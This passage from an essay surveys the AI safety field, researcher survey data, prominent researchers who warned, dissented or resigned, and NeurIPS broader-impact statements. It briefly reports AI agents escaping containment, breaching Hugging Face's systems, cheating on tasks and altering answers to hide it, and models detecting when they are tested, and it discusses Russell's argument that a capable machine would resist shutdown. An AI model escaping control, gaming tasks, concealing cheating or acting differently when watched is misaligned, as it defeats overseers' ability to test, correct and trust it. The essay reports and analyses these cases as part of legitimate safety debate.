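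Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm caused by AI systems. They think it unfortunate that many people in the field reserve the term for future catastrophes. Under their definition, research on bias and research on loss of control would both count as safety, and each would be judged on its merits when competing for support. People would still disagree about how to compare a documented harm with a possible catastrophe, but they couldn't settle the matter by defining one of them as outside safety.

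### How AI safety became an expert community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues used interviews and documents to study this field's origins in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety merged into one community, which maintains itself in four main ways.

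The AI safety community recruits and debates through career advice and web forums, makes forecasts about AI, writes research papers and holds prize competitions. Each activity supports the others. A student might read a forecast on a forum, take advice to work on the problem it describes, win a prize for an essay about it and then publish research that later forecasters cite. At every stage, the people judging the student's work may share the assumption that advanced AI is an existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues think members' moral convictions and their claims to knowledge have become hard to separate, and that members now bring both into companies, universities and government.

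The larger concern in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* is that the stories people tell about AI, including the one about existential threat, help determine what governments fund and what policymakers can imagine. Ahmed asks who gets to define what AI is and what it is for.

One reply is that all fields recruit students, award prizes and train people to share assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including those that study present harms, so their evidence can't show that AI safety is more closed than those communities. We also can't tell whether a belief is true from how it spread. Physicists in 1939 were also a small community with strong convictions about a danger that few outsiders had considered.

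Their study is still a good reason to be careful when counting experts. Agreement among fifty people who learned the subject from the same forum is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty who reached the conclusion separately. The surveys help here, because respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome as everyone else. They can hardly have absorbed the community's whole outlook, though they may have heard its conclusions in the news.

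People sympathetic to the field have made a milder version of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and so avoided academia's problems, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Outside reviewers are slow and often hostile to new subjects, but they are the most likely to notice an assumption that insiders have stopped questioning.

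Critics can be careless about the community's history too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on Ahmed's study, reads Wiener as warning that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it, and treats this danger as separate from how people use them. Wiener did worry about intelligent slaves, but his bottle factory example describes a danger in how people use a machine, since the owner chooses the wrong goal and notices too late. Critics of present systems make a similar complaint when employers tell hiring software to imitate their own past decisions.

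### What changed attitudes

Bostrom's book and the first letters came out just as machine learning was improving quickly and attracting funding. Crediting the debate with changing researchers' minds therefore requires separating its effect from the effects of technical progress and funding. The table lists the main events alongside the findings of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI at the end of each period.

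| Period | Debate | Money and jobs | Capabilities | Want more priority for safety research | Date for even chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to mid-2016 | Bostrom's book, 2015 letter | Musk's grants for safety research, OpenAI founded | AlphaGo wins at Go | 49% | 2061 |
| Mid-2016 to August 2022 | Asilomar principles, Russell's *Human Compatible* | Anthropic founded | GPT-3 | 68% | 2060 |
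| August 2022 to late 2023 | Pause letter, Statement on AI Risk | Boom in AI investment | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 70% | 2047 |

The last two columns show that support for safety research grew mostly before ChatGPT, while the expected date of HLMI moved closer mostly after it. If progress had increased support by convincing researchers that HLMI was near, the two should have changed together.

This is evidence of the debate's influence, but it isn't proof. Progress in AI could also have changed attitudes by putting AI into courts, hospitals and social media, where its failures became visible. "Safety research" can include work on those failures, so a researcher might have wanted more of it after reading about biased software, without ever having thought about superintelligence. The debate about near-term harms may therefore deserve some of the credit that people give to Bostrom and Russell.

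These surveys also lack a good baseline, because the first took place in 2016, after the book and the letter, and can't show how either affected opinion in its first year or two. Researchers became more willing to support work on the danger, but on the whole they didn't become more convinced of it, since the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome didn't change.

Funding was both a cause and a result of the debate. Tallinn paid for the conference that produced the 2015 letter, and days after the letter Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110-130 million in 2024. It estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them technical, and that the technical part had been growing by 21%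 a year. These are rough figures from a secondary source, but they are good enough to test whether the survey results changed because safety researchers had joined the population surveyed.

At that growth rate there were about 410 technical safety researchers in 2023. If all of them were among the 21,800 authors whom Grace and colleagues identified that year, and were five times as likely as others to respond, they would have made up about 9% of respondents. If they all wanted more safety research and everyone else felt as researchers had in 2016, support would have risen from 49% to about 53%, but it reached 70%. So most of the change must have happened among people who did not work on safety, though grants and jobs may have influenced them indirectly by making the subject respectable.

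Jumps in capability explain the timing of the public statements much better. The pause letter named GPT-4 in its main demand. According to Huxiu, *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several signatories wrote that recent progress had surprised them. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist with a decade in the field, said she had been surprised "again and again" despite updating her predictions.

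But researchers can be surprised by a model without knowing what to fear from it. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, combining Good's idea with Szilard's. More than a thousand researchers had also endorsed planning for existential risk at Asilomar, almost six years before ChatGPT. The debate probably did more than progress in AI to persuade researchers that somebody should work on safety, while progress did more to persuade them, including many at AI companies, to say publicly that AI development might have to slow down.

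## Researchers who changed their minds, dissented or resigned

Geoffrey Hinton doubted that people could control a superintelligence years before he campaigned about it. He spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, and joined Google in 2013. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, Raffi Khatchadourian reported a conversation between the two men at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton did not expect the kind of AI they were discussing before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton replied that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling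 more intelligent ones.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, as Lichtenberg recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 or more years away, but no longer thought so. The same month he suggested five to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind for technical reasons. He told *MIT Technology Review* that large language models have at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. He thought its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. Copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and share the results at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. The point about copying is hard to dispute, but the one about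 learning is weaker, because GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount.

Hinton's opinion about control hardly changed between 2015 and 2023. He took on a duty to warn only after his estimated date for superintelligence moved 27 to 42 years closer. On his own view he already had a reason to start in 2015, since 55 years might not be enough for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The timing of his warning therefore depended on his forecast, the part of the argument that sceptics trust least. He has also overestimated the speed of progress. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

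### Why Bengio was late

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In May 2023, two months after signing the pause letter, he told the *Financial Times* that competition between technology companies was "unhealthy" and turning into a vicious circle, according to Fortune (2023). In July he testified at the same Senate hearing as Russell, saying that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only years or decades.

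In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter that Transformer ran on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) explained why he had been slow to take the risks of AI seriously. He wrote that he had long minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he believed "what I needed to believe" to keep doing it. He told himself that the catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would find the fixes in time. ChatGPT made these beliefs too hard to sustain because it showed him that the field was further along than he had assumed.

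Bengio's admission supports the case for a duty to anticipate superintelligence more than it supports the case that superintelligence is dangerous. He had the information and ability to think the problem through, and people he knew had made the case to him, but he says he avoided doing so because the conclusion would have been painful. If other researchers do the same, the field can't rely on them to notice a problem when it becomes urgent, and somebody has to oblige them to look earlier. But a person can reach a true belief for a bad reason, so his admission doesn't show that his earlier view was wrong. He also has reasons to find his present view attractive. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI by a different method. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work, and his letter ends up helping organisations like it recruit.

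Bengio has taken on more of the possible duties than almost anyone. He changed what he works on, warns governments, and asks other people to stop. His evidence has also become more concrete. In 2023 he argued mainly from the pace of progress. In September 2026, according to the text of his speech, he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Those incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of existing systems. Their relevance to superintelligence depends on whether developers learn to prevent such failures faster than the systems improve.

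### LeCun's dissent

LeCun knows as much about neural networks as Hinton or Bengio and thinks they are wrong. He ran AI research at Meta for years and left at the end of 2025 to start a company. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He accepts that machines will one day be smarter than people in every respect, but denies that this will happen soon or suddenly, that large language models will lead to it, and that intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

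LeCun also disputes Russell's central argument, that a capable machine would resist being switched off. When Russell repeated it in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, LeCun answered that such resistance would matter only if people clever enough to build the machine were stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wants designers to add guardrails to the objective and to correct those guardrails as they learn, much as legislators correct the laws that restrain companies.

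Wiener and LeCun disagree more about whether people can correct their mistakes in time than about whether people are stupid enough to make them. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory wasn't a moron, but he noticed his omission too late. LeCun expects engineers to find such omissions while the machines are still weak enough to fix. He compared demands for safe superintelligence to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anybody had built one. Jet engines did become very safe, partly because engineers could study the ones that failed. That method works only while people survive the failures and can still change the design.

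LeCun has therefore done what conditional anticipation requires, publicly and against able opponents. The duty to think through the consequences doesn't oblige anyone to be alarmed by them. His forecasting record, like Hinton's, is mixed. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. That mistake counts against his view of what language models can learn, but it has little bearing on whether an intelligent machine would seek power. He also has a stake in the argument, because his company is betting on a rival to language models.

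### The right to warn

Hinton was famous and near retirement when he spoke out, but younger employees could lose a lot of money by warning the public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the company's governance team, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take anyone's vested shares.

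Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI that spring. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team. The team had been set up to work out how to control superintelligent systems. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, according to Lawfare.

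On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking. They asked companies to give up contracts that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

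The signatories wanted protection for people who carry out the duty to warn, but gave almost no evidence of a particular danger. Platformer's title question is a reasonable complaint about that lack of evidence. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which is some evidence that speaking openly was risky. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

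In Futurism's *Safety Theater*, another signatory, William Saunders, contrasts OpenAI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers built in enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home after an explosion. When Business Insider pointed out to him that Apollo also had bad safety failures, he replied that nobody could develop AGI without risk, and that he only wanted OpenAI to take every reasonable step. That standard doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive, though people would argue over what is reasonable.

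### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. CTV News reports that he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

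Coxon told Axios from first-hand experience that models detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A pretraining researcher is well placed to report this. It matters a great deal because a test is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. Coxon also wrote, based on what he had heard, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press are frightened in private. This gives outsiders a reason to ask those executives for their arguments, but the fear could be mistaken even if it is sincere.

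Coxon took on the duty to stop as well as to warn. He urged other researchers to think twice about their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and argued that preventing a race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities (CTech, *Gambling with our lives*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He nevertheless considers current models low-risk, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

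Hubinger's claim about the missing plan concerns the present state of his own speciality, which few people could know better, and is an admission against his employer's interest. His 10% is a personal forecast. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey also gave at least 10%. However, their question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger didn't explain how he arrived at his figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call it a guess, but a sceptic who rejects it can still be troubled by the missing plan.

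Some readers suspected both men of making a product sound powerful to help sell it. Alexander replied that the leaders of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies. Hubinger's record supports Alexander. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) quotes a 2022 talk, given before Claude existed, in which Hubinger guessed that a model that believed it could kill us would do so. A company can still find a sincere belief useful, so this doesn't settle why firms publicise the danger when they do.

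Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about the industry, accepts that Coxon was sincere but distrusts the forecasts. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he writes that people at the leading laboratories, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. They bet early on deep learning and have repeatedly been right, but he does not think this makes them right about what comes next. He expects AI that helps to build better AI to run into human bottlenecks and tasks at which the models remain weak. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Lambert considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. His estimate is also a long-range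 forecast, and he justifies it no more fully than Hubinger justifies his.

David Robinson's reasons for resigning from OpenAI did not depend on a forecast of superintelligence. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he said are growing as the systems become more capable. He cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and wanted laboratories to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

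OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The best evidence for this had appeared five days earlier, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved a model that fell short in alignment tests. So OpenAI does sometimes stop. But Robinson's point still holds, because a company can learn from its failures only after they happen, and he thinks the next ones may be too large to learn from without serious harm. LeCun's comparison with jet engines assumes that failures will stay small enough to learn from. Of all these insiders, Robinson came closest to conditional anticipation, because he took a method he knew from the inside and worked out what it would lead to if the systems kept improving.

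### Staying or leaving

Bengio ended his letter by telling people who truly put safety first to leave the leading companies. He admitted they had real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

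Some people who stay think that leaving would make things worse. Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic under Hubinger, describes their dilemma in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026): less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in an enormous harm if they continue. Coxon found something closer to fatalism. In an interview with TIME that The Bhutanese reprinted, he says that many colleagues agreed with him about the risks but had accepted the race as a fact, so they focused on trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

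Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA* defended staying. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which is roughly what Coxon did. Alexander supports a global pause, but he wants to keep another plan available in case there isn't one. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises that plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, spend the lead making it safe, and release it at the last possible moment before the rivals catch up.

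Nobody knows the numbers this plan depends on. Suppose a careful company would build a dangerous system in 36 months and its rivals in 42, giving it six months to study the system before anyone else has one. If it speeds up and finishes in 24 months, rivals who copy its methods might finish in 33. The company would gain three months with the system but lose 12 months of research beforehand, and the world would have 33 months to prepare for rivals' systems instead of 42. Speeding up would be worthwhile only if a month of research on the real system were worth more than four months of earlier research, which it might be. But the company would also have to keep control of the system for those nine months, and the head of alignment science at one of the most careful companies says there is no plan yet for doing that with a superintelligence.

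Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate because they don't trust the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He also thinks quitting loudly obviously works, but notes that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it seems.

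Resigning publicly clearly attracts attention, but its other effects are harder to determine. The day before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist had warned that the world was unprepared, and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Leaving can also intensify the AI race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. By September 2026, their company was worth $965 billion and was one of the two companies Coxon accused.

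Both sides tend to overlook that the effect of leaving depends on the researcher's job. Coxon made Anthropic's models more capable before leaving, whereas Hubinger, who is still there, tries to make them safe. The argument that a less conscientious person would fill the post is therefore a better excuse for Hubinger to stay than it would have been for Coxon. Bengio would answer that safety work also helps to sell the models. He may be right about some of it, such as making a chatbot more polite, but he is less likely to be right about research into whether a model is deceiving its developers, which can delay a release.

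The choice also depends on which duty someone is trying to meet. Working out how the next system could fail requires access to it, while someone who wants to warn the public has to be free of an employer's press office and is more credible without shares in the company. Benton has tried to combine access with independence by moving to METR, an outside organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, though this works only as far as companies allow it. He expects little political support for restraint while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier, and wants companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI and to report accidents and near misses.

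In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026), Raymond Douglas describes how incentives, as well as arguments, steadily draw people towards working with the laboratories. By his account, the largest funder of AI safety once spent heavily on a seat on OpenAI's board but has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. He also says that young researchers compete for mentors at the leading companies and hesitate to criticise them. Much of this is his own impression of the community. If he is right, the number of safety researchers who stay is weak evidence that staying is the better choice.

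### Which cases become news

Coxon's post had 159 million views within days. Hubinger's reply had 41 million, although he had been posting similar warnings for years. Coxon was not the first to leave Anthropic over its direction. Newton recalls that a safety researcher who quit in February 2026 to study poetry drew only a little attention, and admits that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first. Lambert thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI's results in mathematics had since made people more receptive to such warnings. The change in coverage shows that the public had become readier to listen, but not that more researchers were worried.

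The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready before Coxon posted, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also told safety campaigners in advance, which Lambert regards as normal practice. A resignation's reach therefore depends partly on how well the person plans it, though planning doesn't make Coxon insincere.

Journalists also choose which researchers to write about. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) featured nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone very soon. An editor could have found nine who disagree, including LeCun, but a researcher who considers the risk, judges it small and keeps working isn't newsworthy. Coverage can also be imprecise. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported a warning about "this decade", which was Coxon's period and ends around 2030, whereas Hubinger's 10% estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036.

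Fear of the consequences, by contrast, makes worried researchers seem fewer than they are. The four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024 would not have appeared in any list of named critics, and others may have kept quiet. Lambert thinks that a substantial group at the leading laboratories shares Coxon's views but isn't sure that it is a majority. Nobody can work out what share of researchers are worried from those who speak publicly, because the press exaggerates their number while some stay silent because of their contracts or careers.

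A single case can still settle some questions. Kokotajlo's was enough to show that OpenAI's exit terms punished criticism, because the same terms applied to his colleagues. Bengio's shows that a leading researcher can avoid a serious argument for years because he dislikes where it leads. But no collection of cases can show whether Bengio or LeCun is right about superintelligence. They won the same prize for the same line of research, and their disagreement didn't arise because one of them knew less about neural networks.

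## What happened when researchers were required to anticipate consequences

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society. Thousands of researchers therefore had to consider what their work might lead to, whether or not they saw the point. The rule didn't mention superintelligence, and researchers wrote mostly about nearer harms such as bias and loss of privacy, but it still shows how they respond when they are required to anticipate consequences.

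### The statement and the checklist

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required all authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and authors with no particular application in mind could write that it was "not applicable". Separately, the organisers could reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for example if its main purpose was to injure people.

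Russell helped organise a workshop about the new rules on the last day of the conference. In the announcement, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the organisers wrote that the rules reflected a recognition that existing research norms had failed to address the effects of AI research.

The compulsory statement lasted one year. On 26 March 2021 the next programme chairs replaced it with a checklist, which also covers topics such as reproducibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors now state whether they have discussed any potential negative impacts on society, and "no" is an acceptable answer. The checklist has no question about benefits, so authors have one less opportunity to advertise their work. However,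 any discussion of impacts now has to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit to nine pages and encouraged authors to use the extra space for this discussion, but authors could use it for other things, such as another experiment.

The checklist is still in force. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook tells authors that they need not include a section on broader impacts but should still consider potential harms. The paper template (NeurIPS, 2026) asks for a short justification of every answer, which was optional in 2021, and NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper. According to the template, the organisers reject any paper without a checklist before review, but answers of "no" or "not applicable" are generally no reason for rejection. NeurIPS is therefore much stricter about whether authors complete the checklist than about how well they have thought about the questions.

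### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Ashurst and colleagues treated anything longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements to see which authors had opted out. They counted 185 opt-outs, about 10% of the papers, though some were borderline.

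| Subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Authors wrote more when their work had an obvious use. But three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the conference had told them they could decline, so the rule did get people to make some effort.

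It is harder to determine how many statements named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues counted words related to "negative", excluding negated uses, and found at least one in 80% of the statements. Words related to "positive" appeared in 90%, and words related to "limitation" in 37%. They call this a crude proxy, and it can overcount or undercount. An author can warn about surveillance without using any word on the list, and "negative" has technical uses in machine learning, as in "false negative". The count also doesn't distinguish specific warnings from vague ones.

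Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues studied what a sample of 300 statements covered and how specific and certain their authors were. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, some authors left out harms, some denied there were any and some mentioned them only briefly. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and the difficulty of interpreting models each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%.

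These were well-established topics by 2020, so most authors seem to have applied worries they already knew about to their own work. That is useful, like checking a building against a fire code, but it is little evidence that they could think of a danger nobody had yet described, which anticipating superintelligence may require.

The instructions didn't specify how far ahead to look, and authors interpreted them very differently. Some considered only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. Others asked only whether their work created a new kind of harm, or discussed its effects on their technical field but not on society. Some apparently confused the statement with the ones funding bodies require, in which applicants are supposed to emphasise benefits.

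The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. Four years later, O'Donovan and colleagues' survey found that misuse was still among researchers' main worries. Most authors spent much less time on their statements. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed people who had submitted papers. Just under half had spent less than an hour on the statement, the vast majority had spent less than two, and 16% had sought outside help.

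Both analyses of the statements came out within a year of the conference, too early to check whether the predicted harms had occurred. They therefore measure effort and subject matter rather than how accurate the predictions were. The rule applied to every author, so the analyses have no comparison group, and some of the thinking might have happened without the rule.

### Why computer scientists seldom look ahead

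*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) examines what researchers do when no form requires them to address consequences. It draws on interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American research universities. Half were professors, and nine worked mainly in AI. The interviewers chose people whose work had led, or could lead, to systems that the public would use, so this group should be more alert to consequences than the average theorist.

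All 20 interviewees said that researchers should anticipate the unintended consequences of their work, but none of them did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. These admissions are more credible than the unanimous agreement, because they are unflattering and hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that consequences don't matter.

Some unintended consequences were not hard to foresee. One participant had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The participant hadn't anticipated this, but accepted it afterwards because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Asking why a spy agency was funding the project would have been enough to foresee this use.

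Other consequences surprised people who had reasonable expectations. A language-processing researcher put a demonstration online, expecting it to attract few users, as most research prototypes do. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave, and the researcher spent nights repairing it.

Several participants thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too obscure for anybody to misuse. They also blamed the pressure to publish quickly. One said that projects had to overcome technical obstacles but never treated unintended consequences as an obstacle. Many wanted a method for thinking about consequences. Tools for this already exist, such as packs of cards with questions for designers, but nobody in the study reported using them.

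Dent suggests a simple method, which is to ask how a user acting in good faith might go wrong. In 2016 a Tesla driver died after using the car's assisted mode in conditions it was not designed for. One federal agency found no safety defect in the software, but another concluded that the automatic controls had played a major part in the accident. The driver had been able to turn them on where they were unsafe. Designers who asked Dent's question would have considered this possibility.

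Most of the participants in the study had learned about consequences from the effects of their own research. Eighteen had seen their work produce unintended effects, and 13 of them described how this changed a later decision. Learning this way works well when the harm is an offensive picture in a trial or a demonstration that breaks, but it would not work for a permanent loss of control.

### Objections and the defence

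The most common objection to the NeurIPS statements is that they were boilerplate. Only the presence of a statement, not its content, affected an author's career, so authors had every reason to write something harmless and return to their experiments. One person interviewed by Do and colleagues called such statements "a bandage" on a deeper problem, the failure to ask whether a project should go ahead at all. Another pointed out that the statements make researchers think about society when they are writing up a study, after they have already designed it.

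Authors also had little training. A new professor in the study felt responsible for the consequences of research but "incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". It was also never clear who the statements were for. A legislator needs an explanation in plain language, another researcher needs technical detail, and a reviewer mainly needs to know whether the paper is good.

*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) defends the statements partly on the grounds that they can serve as a layman's guide to a new technology and show that the people who build it acknowledge some responsibility to society. Some authors whom Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed said that the most valuable part was having to think. Ashurst and colleagues add that 2020 was a poor test, since authors had little official guidance and few examples to follow, and good practice takes time to develop.

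The guidance improved in August 2021, when *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Samy Bengio, Yoshua's brother, with Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) set out advice for authors and reviewers. The practice also spread to other conferences. In 2022 the main computer-vision conference strongly encouraged authors to discuss consequences. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the leading conferences on language processing, uses a checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one. In 2025 it began publishing authors' answers with their papers at one of these conferences (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

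These are improvements in the rules, but there is much less evidence that researchers have made a habit of anticipating consequences. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) still described thinking about ethics as "relatively new to many authors". Do and colleagues published their interviews nearly three years after the first statements were due, and their participants still looked ahead only when a form required it or an accident prompted it, though fewer than half worked in AI.

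The study gives somewhat better support to teaching. One professor described a student who used what they had learned in an ethics class to notice serious ethical problems in a project that everyone else had missed. Early objections from colleagues also helped. Three participants had abandoned a project or an idea because of its possible consequences, including one whose supervisor rejected it at the start because it could have harmful uses. This is the study's most useful result for anyone designing an obligation, because a researcher who foresees a problem at the start can still build something else.

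### The exemption for general methods

The current NeurIPS rules are badly suited to superintelligence. The handbook lists eight areas of particular concern, including discrimination, surveillance, the environment and human rights, but loss of control isn't one of them. Under "safety", authors should consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could injure or kill people, including through side effects. An author already worried about a machine like Wiener's bottle factory could raise it there, but nothing in the list would prompt other authors to consider it.

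The checklist guidelines also exempt much of the research most relevant to superintelligence. NeurIPS tells authors to point out a harmful application if they see "a direct path" to it. Someone who improves an image generator might therefore mention faked pictures, but someone who invents a general algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it could help people train image generators faster. NeurIPS (2022) included the same exemption.

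The exemption makes sense for faked pictures, because otherwise every paper on training methods would contain the same paragraph about them. But if anyone builds a superintelligence, general methods will probably contribute most to it. If a hundred papers each reduce the cost of training a model by 2%, each author can truthfully say that their paper makes almost no difference to what people can build. Together, though, the papers multiply the cost by 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so a $1 billion training run would cost about $130 million. No single paper has a direct path to that result, so reviewers who apply a rule to one paper at a time will miss it.

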